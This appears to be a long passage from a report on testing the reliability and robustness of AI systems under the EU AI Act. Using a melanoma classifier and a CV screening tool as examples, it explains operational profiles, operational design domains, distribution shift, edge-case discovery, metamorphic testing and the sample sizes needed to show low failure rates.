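The *training distribution* is the mix of examples the model learned from. The melanoma company may have obtained most of its photographs from two specialist hospitals, where a third of the lesions were melanomas and a technician controlled the light. The *test set* is the collection of photographs the company uses to measure performance. Developers often create it by setting aside a random part of their data, which gives it the same mix as the training data. A good score then shows only that the model works on more photographs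 from those two hospitals.

The *intended domain* is the set of inputs and conditions the provider says the system can handle. It does not specify how often each occurs. For the classifier, the domain might be photographs of adults of any skin type, taken by clinic staff on a supported phone. It could include photographs taken in dim rooms without specifying whether they make up 1% or 20% of the total. The operational distribution also includes the photographs that practices will send from outside the domain, such as one of a child's mole.

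The inputs a system meets vary from customer to customer. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability depends on how people use software as well as on the software itself, because one user may often enter inputs that trigger a fault while another rarely does. Suppose the classifier finds 97% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin. It then finds about 97% overall in a practice where 2% of melanomas are on dark skin, but about 92% in a practice where 30% are. If the threshold is 95%, the product meets it in the first practice but not in the second, and an average over all customers would hide this difference.

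### Operational profiles

Software engineers were estimating patterns of use long before modern AI. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), which came out of work at AT&T Bell Labs, sets out a systematic way to determine an *operational profile*, a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In its basic form, the profile lists all of the software's operations and the probability of each. In Musa's (1999) example of a call-forwarding service, 18% of operations are answered voice calls to subscribers without pagers, and 17% are unanswered voice calls to the same group.

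Testers then divide their work in the same proportions. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives another version of the example, in which fax calls make up 17% of use and so get 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each operation, testers choose each kind of input with equal probability. A fax to a local number, for instance, is as likely to be chosen as any other kind of fax, even if most real faxes are local.

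That shortcut doesn't work for the melanoma classifier. It has essentially one operation, assessing a photograph, so almost all the variation that matters is within that operation. The company has to estimate how often different properties of the photographs, such as light and skin type, will occur.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles start by describing the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the automated system to work, including the area, type of road, weather and time of day. The concept is entering vehicle law. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a draft from earlier that year required manufacturers to describe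 geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has adapted the idea to machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency asks applicants to define the operating conditions of the whole system, and then a more detailed ODD for the part that contains the model. The ODD guides how applicants select training data and monitor inputs in operation. The permitted range of one condition can depend on another, so the melanoma company might support an older phone in daylight but not in a dim room.

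*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the ODD for aircraft by the data that a model receives, whereas makers of self-driving cars usually define theirs by driving scenarios, such as a car pulling out at a junction. The data-based approach suits the classifier better, since the classifier assesses single photographs rather than events that unfold over time.

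An ODD of this kind is an intended domain. A tester can use it to check whether the tests include every important condition, but Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs shows why this check isn't enough, since both testers included both animals.

### Adding frequencies

Wiesbrock therefore proposes giving each part of the ODD a probability. If three sevenths of the animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, a seventh of the test pictures should show black dogs. A test set with equal numbers of every combination of species, colour and snout length would not match the mix of animals in Germany.

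The ISO/IEC draft on robustness, introduced in the previous section, similarly lists nominal ranges, categories and expected distributions among the attributes that a provider can use to describe its data. For the classifier, the start of such a description might look like this, with invented figures:

| Property | Range in the intended domain | Expected share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight; bright lamp; dim room | 55%; 35%; 10% |
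| Phone | Recent model; older supported model | 90%; 10% |
| Skin | Light; medium; dark | 60%; 32%; 8% |
| Age of patient | 18–39; 40–64; 65 or over | 25%; 40%; 35% |
| Obstruction | None; hair; pen marks | 85%; 12%; 3% |

These figures don't determine how often two properties occur together. If lighting and phone age are unrelated, 1% of photographs come from an older phone in a dim room. If the practices with older phones also tend to have poor lighting, the share could be as high as 10%. The software may well fail most often on these photographs.

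Listing the probability of every combination of conditions by hand soon becomes unmanageable. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller enters how often each property occurs and describes how one influences another, and algorithms calculate the remaining probabilities. He demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where weather, track and signals can combine in very many ways.

Deciding how finely to divide the photographs is also hard. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system is equally likely to fail on every sample in a class. If the classifier does worse under yellow lamps than in weak daylight, "dim room" should become two classes. He concedes that nobody can realistically do this systematically, but reports that in his experiments even rough statistical models gave significantly better results than choosing combinations without regard to their frequency. Zhao points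 out that two photographs that look identical to a person can get different answers from an AI model. Even a narrow class may therefore contain both successes and failures.

Once the company has classes and frequencies, it can combine them with its test results. The overall failure rate is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

where p is the share of use in a class and f is the failure rate in that class. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply this approach to very small cells of the input space. They estimate how reliably the model classifies inputs in each cell, weight the cells by the operational profile, and obtain a probability of misclassification per input. They demonstrated their tool only on simplified cases.

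Because the formula applies the weights afterwards, the test set doesn't need the same mix as real use. A company can test hundreds of photographs from dim rooms and then give them their proper weight. An assessor shouldn't reject a test set just because it has a higher share of difficult photographs than real use does. The assessor needs to see the weights and the evidence for them.

### When the frequencies are wrong

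Suppose the classifier fails on 0.1% of ordinary images and 10% of difficult ones, and the company believes that 1% of images in use are difficult. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

If 3% of images are actually difficult, it becomes

0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 0.4%

The failure rate has doubled, although the software and the test results have not changed. Over 100,000 images, there would be about 400 failures instead of 200. If the company had set its limit at 0.3%, the product would pass only if difficult images made up no more than about 2% of use. That share does not depend on the model, and the company may have estimated it far less carefully than the failure rates.

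A small sample of real use is not enough to estimate how often difficult images occur. If the true share is 3%, a log of 100 images will contain at most one difficult image about a fifth of the time. A later section covers how many cases the test itself needs.

Zhao describes a similar effect with a real model. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. When researchers changed only the assumed mix of the two tasks, their estimate of the model's reliability changed substantially. With simple weighting, a user who does four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 84% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 62% of the time. The study also assumed its mixes, so it doesn't establish how reliable the model was for any actual group of users.

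Musa argues in a StickyMinds article that an operational profile is far better than none, even if the estimated rates contain errors. This is convincing when the profile is used to divide up testers' time, since a moderate error only misdirects some effort. It is less reassuring when the profile is used to decide whether a product passes. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles where precise frequencies can't be defended. The melanoma company could report a failure rate of 0.2% to 0.4%, based on difficult inputs making up 1% to 3% of the total, and compare the higher figure with its limit.

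### Inside and outside the domain

An input can be rare and still fall within a system's intended domain. The ISO/IEC draft separates *in-domain robustness*, which concerns special conditions within that domain, from robustness outside it, which it abbreviates as OOD. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and English technical terms that have become part of German are in-domain, while Austrian German is out-of-domain.

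Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows customers what would happen if they used it in Vienna, and doesn't imply that the company designed it for such speakers. For the classifier, hair across a mole is an in-domain difficulty, and a photograph of a child's mole is out-of-domain. The company could test children's moles to find out whether a warning in the manual is enough or the app should refuse such photographs. Under the draft, handing over to a person is one way to achieve robustness, but the tester then has to measure how reliably the system detects when to hand over.

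In another of the draft's examples, the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in use 80% of speakers are men. Although the company planned for both, the draft treats the changed mix as a robustness concern because its OOD category also includes data with a different distribution. Unlike an ordinary ODD, the draft's concept of a domain can include how often each kind of input occurs. A different mix doesn't always make performance worse. If the recogniser got 96% of men's words right and 90% of women's, its overall score would rise from 93% to 94.8%, with no change in its accuracy for women.

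The boundary gives providers an incentive to classify any input their software handles badly as out-of-domain. The draft requires them to define and document the domain, and an assessor can compare that definition with the intended purpose and the sales material. If 15% of a typical practice's patients have dark skin, a provider that sells to ordinary practices can hardly classify dark skin as out-of-domain. The draft also counts deliberately misleading inputs as in-domain, but a survey of normal use can't show how often they will occur, because that depends on the attacker.

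### Three ways the distribution can move

Even a careful estimate can be wrong by the time doctors use the product. Tamponi and colleagues use "natural robustness" to mean a model's ability to cope with changes that arise naturally in its surroundings. These changes are also called distribution shift, and statisticians usually distinguish three kinds, each of which calls for a different remedy.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but a given photograph is as likely to show a melanoma as before. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of melanomas in good light and 89% in poor light. With 10% of melanoma photographs taken in poor light, it finds 94.4% overall. If doctors start using it on home visits and that share rises to 40%, it finds 92.6%. The company can reweight its existing results to match the new share if it has already tested enough photographs in poor light. But if the change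 is a new phone that automatically smooths skin texture, the old results may not apply and the company needs new photographs.

Changes that look harmless to people can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In one experiment that Zhao describes, researchers changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao notes that this doesn't measure how often such formats cause failures in use. The experiment also tested a language model, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a skin classifier would lose in a new clinic. But it is a good reason for the CV firm to find out which layouts applicants use, particularly if its tool contains a language model.

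**The outcome frequencies change.** This is called *label shift* or prior probability shift. In the general practices of the previous section, 20 of 10,000 lesions were melanomas, and the cautious setting caused about 53 false alarms for each melanoma it found. Suppose pharmacies now offer the software to any customer who is curious about a mole, and only 2 in 10,000 lesions are melanomas. If the melanomas and benign lesions look the same as before, the software still finds 95% of melanomas, but it causes about 526 false alarms for each melanoma it finds. The company can calculate this from its existing results once it knows the new frequency, and may decide to move the cut-off or stay out of pharmacies.

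**Concept shift** is a change in the link between input and outcome. For example, pathologists might revise their criteria so that some lesions they used to call benign now count as early melanomas. Suppose the classifier found 19 of 20 melanomas under the old criteria. The new criteria add five lesions, and it flags one of them. It now finds 20 of 25, so its recall has fallen from 95% to 80% even though nobody has changed the software or the photographs. Reweighting can't correct for this, because some of the old labels are now wrong. The company has to have the photographs relabelled, and probably retrain the model.

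In practice, these shifts often occur together. A practice with older patients will see more melanomas and more sun-damaged skin, which may make the photographs harder to assess. The company therefore can't assume that adjusting for the number of melanomas is enough. The same shifts can happen gradually after sale, and the provider then has to detect them through monitoring.

### Before the first sale

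A company with a new product could object that it has no operational distribution to test against, because nobody has used the software yet and any input frequencies would be guesses.

According to Musa's StickyMinds article, experience suggests that estimating the rates is usually not difficult, though new users of operational profiles often worry about it. The rates may be available from a previous release or a similar system. For a new product, Musa suggests the business case, since a company that expects to make money must have estimated how much customers will use each function. The melanoma company could ask about light, phones and image quality at a service that already receives photographs of moles from general practitioners. Cancer registries record how common melanoma is in different age groups. The CV firm has an even better source, because its customers probably have thousands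 of past applications.

These sources only approximate the inputs a system will meet in use. Zhao warns that records of use can contain too few cases from important groups, that privacy rules limit what companies can collect, and that users report problems selectively. The new product may also change what people do. A doctor who can check a mole in ten seconds may photograph many that would previously have seemed too harmless to check, which would lower the share of melanomas among the photographed moles. A pilot in doctors' practices can reveal this effect, which old referral records can't show.

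Article 60 of the AI Act provides a legal route for such a pilot before sale. It originally covered only Annex III systems, but since the 2026 amendments it has also covered products like the classifier. Under the conditions set in 2024, the provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, though the provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. For the CV tool, the simplest arrangement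 would be for recruiters to decide without seeing its scores, so that an applicant couldn't lose a job because of the test.

A company can also apply to join a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled environment in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of innovative AI for a limited time before sale. The two agree on a specific plan. This could give a company an early opinion on whether its estimate of the operational distribution is credible. But Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that companies may stay away because they may worry about confidentiality, the authority can't relax the legal rules for them, and completing the programme doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Ahern also warns that authorities may interpret the Act differently from one national sandbox to another, which could encourage companies to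 shop around for the most convenient one.

A pilot provides much better evidence about inputs than about missed cancers. If 20 practices each take ten photographs a week for six months, the company gets about 5,200 photographs. That is enough for a useful estimate of how many come from dim rooms, although photographs from one practice will resemble each other. But if 2 in 1,000 lesions are melanomas, only about ten of the photographs will show one, far too few to measure well how often the system misses them. The company can use the pilot to estimate how often each condition occurs, and a larger test set with many more melanomas to estimate the failure rates.

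The pilot's sample can still distort the result. Practices that volunteer for a software trial may have newer phones and more enthusiastic staff than the average customer, and patients who refuse consent may differ from those who agree. The company can try to recruit less well-equipped practices. If it can't find enough, it can assume a larger share of difficult photographs than the pilot recorded.

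## What an edge case is and how testers find them

Even a good six-month pilot may not include a single melanoma without pigment or a mole inside a tattoo. Testers call such inputs *edge cases* and look for them deliberately, because waiting for them to turn up would take too long. Article 15 doesn't mention edge cases, but *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists stress testing with extreme loads or edge cases among the checks an assessor can use for that article.

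In this report, an edge case is an input or combination of conditions that is rare or near a limit of the intended domain, and on which the system is more likely than usual to fail. Rarity alone isn't enough, since a photo of a mole taken on 29 February is rare but no harder to assess than any other.

Engineers who work on automated driving use the term less consistently. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes one proposal, in which an edge case has one extreme condition, such as very low visibility, while a *corner case* combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Many papers treat the two terms as synonyms, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) defines a corner case as any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour,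 however common it is. That definition is little help in planning a test, because a tester can recognise a corner case only after the system has failed on it.

### Five things people call edge cases

Five different ideas often share the name, and each creates a different task for the provider.

| What is unusual | Melanoma example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A rare input | A melanoma with almost no pigment | Handle it |
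| A boundary condition | A photograph at the lowest resolution the app accepts | Handle it |
| A combination of ordinary conditions | A mole inside a tattoo on dark skin, in poor light | Handle it, or ask for a better photograph |
| An input outside the intended domain | A photograph of a dog | Detect and refuse it |
| Foreseeable misuse | A user applies a beauty filter to the photograph first | Warn against it, or prevent it by design |

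The AI Act contains no such list. The tasks follow from the intended purpose and the risk analysis.

Melanomas without much pigment can look pink and harmless. The company can't usefully exclude them from the intended domain, because a doctor usually learns that a patient has this subtype only after a biopsy. The software doesn't have to find every case to handle the subtype, but if it finds a smaller share of these melanomas than of others, the instructions for use should disclose it.

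The company has even less excuse at the lowest resolution it accepts, because it set that limit and can raise it if performance there is too poor.

The tattooed mole combines dark skin, a tattoo and poor light. The software may have passed a separate test for each condition without the company testing all three together. The app can prompt the doctor to switch on a lamp, but that won't help with the tattoo. If the software can't assess tattooed skin, the company can openly exclude it, so the doctor will know to examine those moles without the software.

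A classifier gives a score to any image, so without a separate check it may well classify a photograph of a dog as benign. An assessor can ask how many out-of-domain photographs the app rejected, and how many valid ones it rejected by mistake. Some excluded images are harder to detect than photographs of pets. A child's mole can look just like an adult's, so to exclude children the app would do better to have the user enter the patient's age.

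The software may be unable to tell that someone has smoothed the skin in a photograph with a filter. The company can warn users against filters, or it can make them hard to apply by having the app take the photograph itself and accept no uploads. Article 9(5) puts reducing risk through design ahead of giving users information, so if the company chooses the warning, an assessor can fairly ask why.

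ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, separates direct from indirect misuse (ISO, 2022). Direct misuse can itself cause the system to behave dangerously, as when a driver uses a motorway function in town and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse removes a safeguard, as when a driver who should be watching the road falls asleep. Filtering a photograph is direct misuse of the software, while a doctor who trusts an all-clear without looking at the mole misuses it indirectly.

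ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. In a draft of the standard, ISO (2021) gave the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. A later section covers deliberate attacks on AI systems.

### Rare overall, but routine for one group

In the invented profile in the previous section, 8% of photographs showed dark skin. A company might therefore call dark skin an edge case, but for a patient with dark skin, only the system's performance on dark skin matters.

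Some definitions avoid the problem by measuring rarity against something other than the whole population. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case relative to the training data, so bad weather is no longer one once the data include it. By that standard, dark skin is a corner case only for a company that collected too few photographs of it. This definition usefully shifts attention from the patients to the company's data. But adding photographs doesn't guarantee that the software works well on dark skin, so the company still has to test it.

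It is more useful to ask whether a condition is temporary or a lasting trait of the person. Poor lighting could affect a photograph of anyone's mole, and the doctor can take another in better light. If a system performs poorly on dark skin, however, the weakness affects the same patients every time.

The same thing can happen with the CV tool. Suppose it misreads a fifth of the applications that list a foreign degree, because it doesn't recognise the degree's name. It will probably make the same mistake at every employer that uses it, and an applicant could miss out on dozens of jobs because of one fault.

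A condition of this kind can still be an edge case in a count of all inputs. But the provider should calculate a separate result for the people it affects when deciding whether the product passes, as in the earlier example of recall on light and dark skin. People belong to too many small groups for any provider to test them all, so it is reasonable to require separate results only where the condition stays with the person and there is some reason to expect worse performance. For very small groups, such as people with albinism, the provider may never find enough melanomas to measure recall. It should then tell doctors that it doesn't know how well the software works for these patients, or exclude them from the intended purpose.

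### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is a *triggering condition*. The standard is written for road vehicles and doesn't bind the melanoma company, but its way of sorting scenarios also works for other products.

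| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a clear photograph in good light | Area 2: a dim room, where the company has measured lower recall |
| Unknown | Area 4: nail varnish in the picture, which nobody has tested and which makes no difference | Area 3: a sunscreen whose shine hides the edge of a mole, which nobody at the company has thought of |

The developer should evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it by changing the product, and should reduce area 3 through testing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes the usual path. A test uncovers an unknown hazard, which moves it from area 3 to area 2, and engineers then find a remedy that moves it to area 1. If the remedy is to train the model on the photographs that caused the failure, the developer needs new photographs of the same condition to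 check that the remedy worked.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. Fixing 50 strange failures that each occur once in a decade may help patients less than fixing one that occurs every day in dim rooms.

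The grid doesn't show when a company has searched enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the standard assumes that developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before the vehicles are in use. Companies also have an incentive not to search, because one that never looks for hazards will have nothing in area 2. An assessor who receives a short list of known hazards should therefore ask how the company searched for others.

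### Starting from what engineers know

*Hazard analysis* can begin before there is any software to test. The team writes down what the system should do, then works through possible deviations with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies this to automatic braking, where the deviations are no braking when the car needs it, too much braking, and too little. For each deviation, the team asks how much harm it could do and what might trigger it.

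For the melanoma classifier, "no" prompts the team to consider a melanoma that the software doesn't flag. The team can then apply the same words to the photograph. There may be no mole in the frame, more than one mole, or less than a whole mole because the doctor held the phone too close. Each answer suggests a test. The method takes little effort, but the results depend on who takes part. A dermatologist will think of melanomas under fingernails, while a software engineer may not.

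*Boundary-value analysis* looks for failures at the limits of what a system accepts. The tester identifies each limit and tries values just below it, exactly on it and just above it. If the app requires photographs at least 1,000 pixels wide, the tester submits widths of 999, 1,000 and 1,001. If a programmer wrote "more than 1,000" where the specification required "at least 1,000", the app will wrongly reject the 1,000-pixel photograph. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), a paper on the analysis of software logic, includes conditions at an exact threshold among its kinds of edge case and describes edge cases as where defects most commonly occur.

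This works well for the app's resolution check, which is an ordinary rule in code. The model behind it will probably get worse gradually as resolution falls, rather than work at 1,000 pixels and fail at 999, so the tester should also measure recall at several widths. If the software finds 95% of melanomas at 2,000 pixels, 94% at 1,500 and 86% at 1,000, the company has set the limit too low, even if the check works perfectly.

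Testers can also combine limits, for example by using the lowest resolution in the dimmest permitted light. The section on coverage explains how they count such combinations.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

An earlier section suggested changing the name on a CV to see whether it affects the score. This is an example of *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester alters an input, knowing how the change should affect the output, if at all, and compares the two results. The expected relationship between the results is called a *metamorphic relation*. For example, if the tester rotates a photograph of a mole by 90 degrees, the classifier's answer should stay the same, whether or not the mole is a melanoma.

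The method dates from 1998. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) identifies choosing the relations as the method's main difficulty. Rotation is a safe choice for the classifier, but "a larger mole should never get a lower score" is more doubtful, because some large moles are harmless birthmarks.

Testers also have to decide how much change in the output to tolerate. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades changes as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. For the melanoma classifier, a change in score from 0.71 to 0.70 hardly matters, but a change from 0.51 to 0.49 matters if the cut-off is 0.50, because the doctor then gets a different answer.

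A recent experiment shows both the appeal of the method and how easily it can mislead. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tested three models that predict heart disease, using the records of 61 patients. For conditions that should raise the risk, they used the rule

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

where x is the patient's record, x′ is the same record after the change, f is the predicted risk, and ε is a tolerance of 0.01. When they added five years to each patient's age, one model never broke the rule, while the other two broke it for 33% and 39% of patients. When they increased ST depression, a warning sign on an electrocardiogram, the models broke the rule for 77% to 87% of patients. All three had a respectable AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, so the usual test would not have revealed this.

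Reversed labels in the data could also produce figures like these, so the models may not be at fault. The labels are worth checking because Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, whereas the figure in the original version of the data set is about 46%. Another of their relations required the prediction to stay the same when they swapped the patient's sex, although men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women. Doctors had not yet reviewed the relations. An assessor who receives metamorphic test results should ask who approved each relation and on what evidence.

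Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by making every blood pressure value negative and retraining the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007. The metamorphic test on blood pressure couldn't run, because a filter for physically impossible values had excluded every patient. The filter exposed the fault, but a simple range check on the input data would have too.

How often a classifier fails also depends on the kind of change made to the image. In *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020), three image classifiers misrecognised an average of 23% of the images produced by one method and 39% of those produced by another. A classifier that passes the rotation test may therefore fail when a tester changes the background.

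Marco Tulio Ribeiro and three colleagues applied similar ideas to language systems in 2020 with a method called CheckList. The tester first lists the abilities the system needs, such as understanding negation or handling typing errors, and then writes up to three kinds of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. In the researchers' own user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

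The ISO/IEC draft on robustness uses CheckList as an example. With CheckList, a tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text and check that the output stays the same, or add a positive phrase and check that a sentiment detector doesn't become less confident that the text is positive. For the CV tool, a typing error in a street name shouldn't change an applicant's score, and adding a qualification that the vacancy asks for shouldn't lower it. A tool that gives everyone the same score would pass both tests, so the firm also needs minimum functionality tests, such as checking that the tool ranks a qualified electrician above an applicant with no training for an electrician's job.

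### Learning from incidents and field logs

Incident records contain failures that nobody anticipated. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles to create tests for a simulated car. They started with 2,295 crashes and removed those whose descriptions the authorities had withheld, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235, of which 214 were at intersections and one was in a traffic circle. They used a language model to turn the descriptions into scenarios and selected 20 varied ones for testing.

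This approach can miss important crashes because it selects those the simulator can easily reproduce. That criterion excluded about seven in eight of the usable descriptions. A company that builds its tests from incidents should therefore list the incidents it leaves out and find another way to test the serious ones.

The melanoma company has a harder problem, since a crash is obvious immediately but a missed melanoma may come to light only months later, in another clinic. It could instead look for signs of trouble in its logs. ISO 21448 requires carmakers to define, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in use, and Reichenbächer and colleagues mention unexpected driver takeovers as one thing to record. For the classifier, the equivalent would be a doctor who refers a patient despite an all-clear. The company could ask for the biopsy result, if the clinic is allowed to share it.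 For a first product, it would have to rely on a pilot, published cases and what is known about competitors' failures.

### Using simulation to search for failures

In a simulator, testers can try thousands of situations that would be dangerous or slow to create in reality. Choosing them at random wastes much of the effort on easy ones, so testers use search methods that learn from each result. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to automated driving. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, and the search varies both speeds and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

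It starts with 20 varied combinations, runs them and scores how close each came to a dangerous outcome. It then favours the most dangerous combinations, mixes their values, changes them slightly and runs the new ones. It repeats this until time runs out, then gives the tester a list of all the failures it found.

A detailed simulator is slow, but a fast one leaves things out. In this scenario, the fast simulator gave the car the pedestrian's exact position, so it could not reveal a failure to detect the pedestrian. It could also produce crashes that didn't happen in the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues first ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a model to predict when the two would agree. The search then used the fast simulator where agreement was likely and the detailed one elsewhere. Across three driving scenarios, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures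 that were confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search using that simulator alone.

Testers can also start from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that simulated drives without a failure contained many near misses, and that small changes often turned these into failures. The melanoma company could start with melanomas that its software barely flagged.

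Language models can also propose test cases. Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. They compared 512 layouts designed by a language model with two sets of 512 random layouts, and ran each layout 50 times. The robot succeeded in about 80% of runs on the random layouts and less often on the language model's. The descriptions of the worst layouts suggested that the robot struggled with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point.

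The comparison is not quite fair, because the language model's layouts usually had the maximum number of tiles and obstacles, while the random layouts varied. Some of the extra failures may come from more crowded rooms. The language model's layouts also sometimes exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, and failures in those layouts are outside the robot's intended domain. Hodge and colleagues found that their method covered less of the space than random generation, and they recommend using both.

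Searches of this kind show that failures exist, but not how often they will occur in use, because testers deliberately look for the worst conditions. The next section explains how to estimate failure rates.

The melanoma company could run a similar search by darkening, blurring and tilting photographs of known melanomas until the software stops flagging them. This search has the same weakness as the fast driving simulator. A digitally darkened photograph may lack the grain that a phone camera adds in a dim room, so the software might pass the simulated test and fail on the real photograph. The company should check the results with some real photographs taken in dim rooms, including under conditions where the simulation found no problem, because checking only the simulated failures would not reveal those the simulation missed.

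## How many tests it takes to show a low failure rate

To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to draw cases at random from the operational distribution and count the failures. If the cases are chosen another way, the tester has to correct for that. The lower the failure rate the company wants to claim, the more cases it needs.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. It handles one randomly drawn input correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of n independently drawn inputs correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

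If p is 1%, a run of 100 passes still happens about 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. A run of 299 passes happens just under 5% of the time. After such a run, the tester can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In general, the tester needs the smallest n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p. Showing a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many tests.

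"95% confidence" means that a product with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this test no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular product has a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how good the product was likely to be before testing.

If failures occur, the tester needs to run more tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on autonomous vehicles, gives the general formula. The tester adds up the probabilities of each number of failures from 0 to k in n tests, and chooses n so that the total is at most 5%.

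| Failure rate to exclude, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The company has to choose a column before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,742, hoping to see no more. This gives a product with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% a second chance to pass, raising its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

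A test that allows no failures will also often reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would get through 2,995 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail on no more than about one input in 28,000. A company with a good system may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

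### Choosing what to count

Suppose the melanoma company counts every photographed lesion as one test and every missed melanoma as a failure. If 2 in 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the program that labels everything benign has a failure rate of only 0.2%. It would pass all 299 tests on randomly chosen lesions more than half the time, and the company could then correctly report that the program misses a melanoma in fewer than 1% of lesions.

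Counting melanomas avoids this. To exclude a miss rate of 5% or more, the software has to find all 59 melanomas in a test set of 59. To collect that many by photographing every mole that worries a general practitioner, the company would need about 29,500 lesions, so it has good reason to use hospital archives. But it has to show that the archived melanomas resemble those its customers will photograph.

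### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every test as independent. Suppose the company has 299 photographs of melanomas from 59 patients, about five each, and the software flags them all. If the photographs are independent, this excludes a miss rate of 1% or more. If photographs of the same melanoma always pass or fail together, the company has effectively run only 59 tests, which exclude a miss rate of 5% or more. The correct limit is probably between the two, and the company can estimate it by checking how often the software gives different answers for the same patient. Photographs from one clinic or one phone can also tend to pass or fail together.

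The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases the software will meet in use. If all 59 melanomas were photographed in good light, software that misses every melanoma photographed in a dim room could still get the same result. If 10% of melanoma photographs in real use were taken in dim rooms, that software's true miss rate would be at least 10%, twice the rate the company thought it had excluded.

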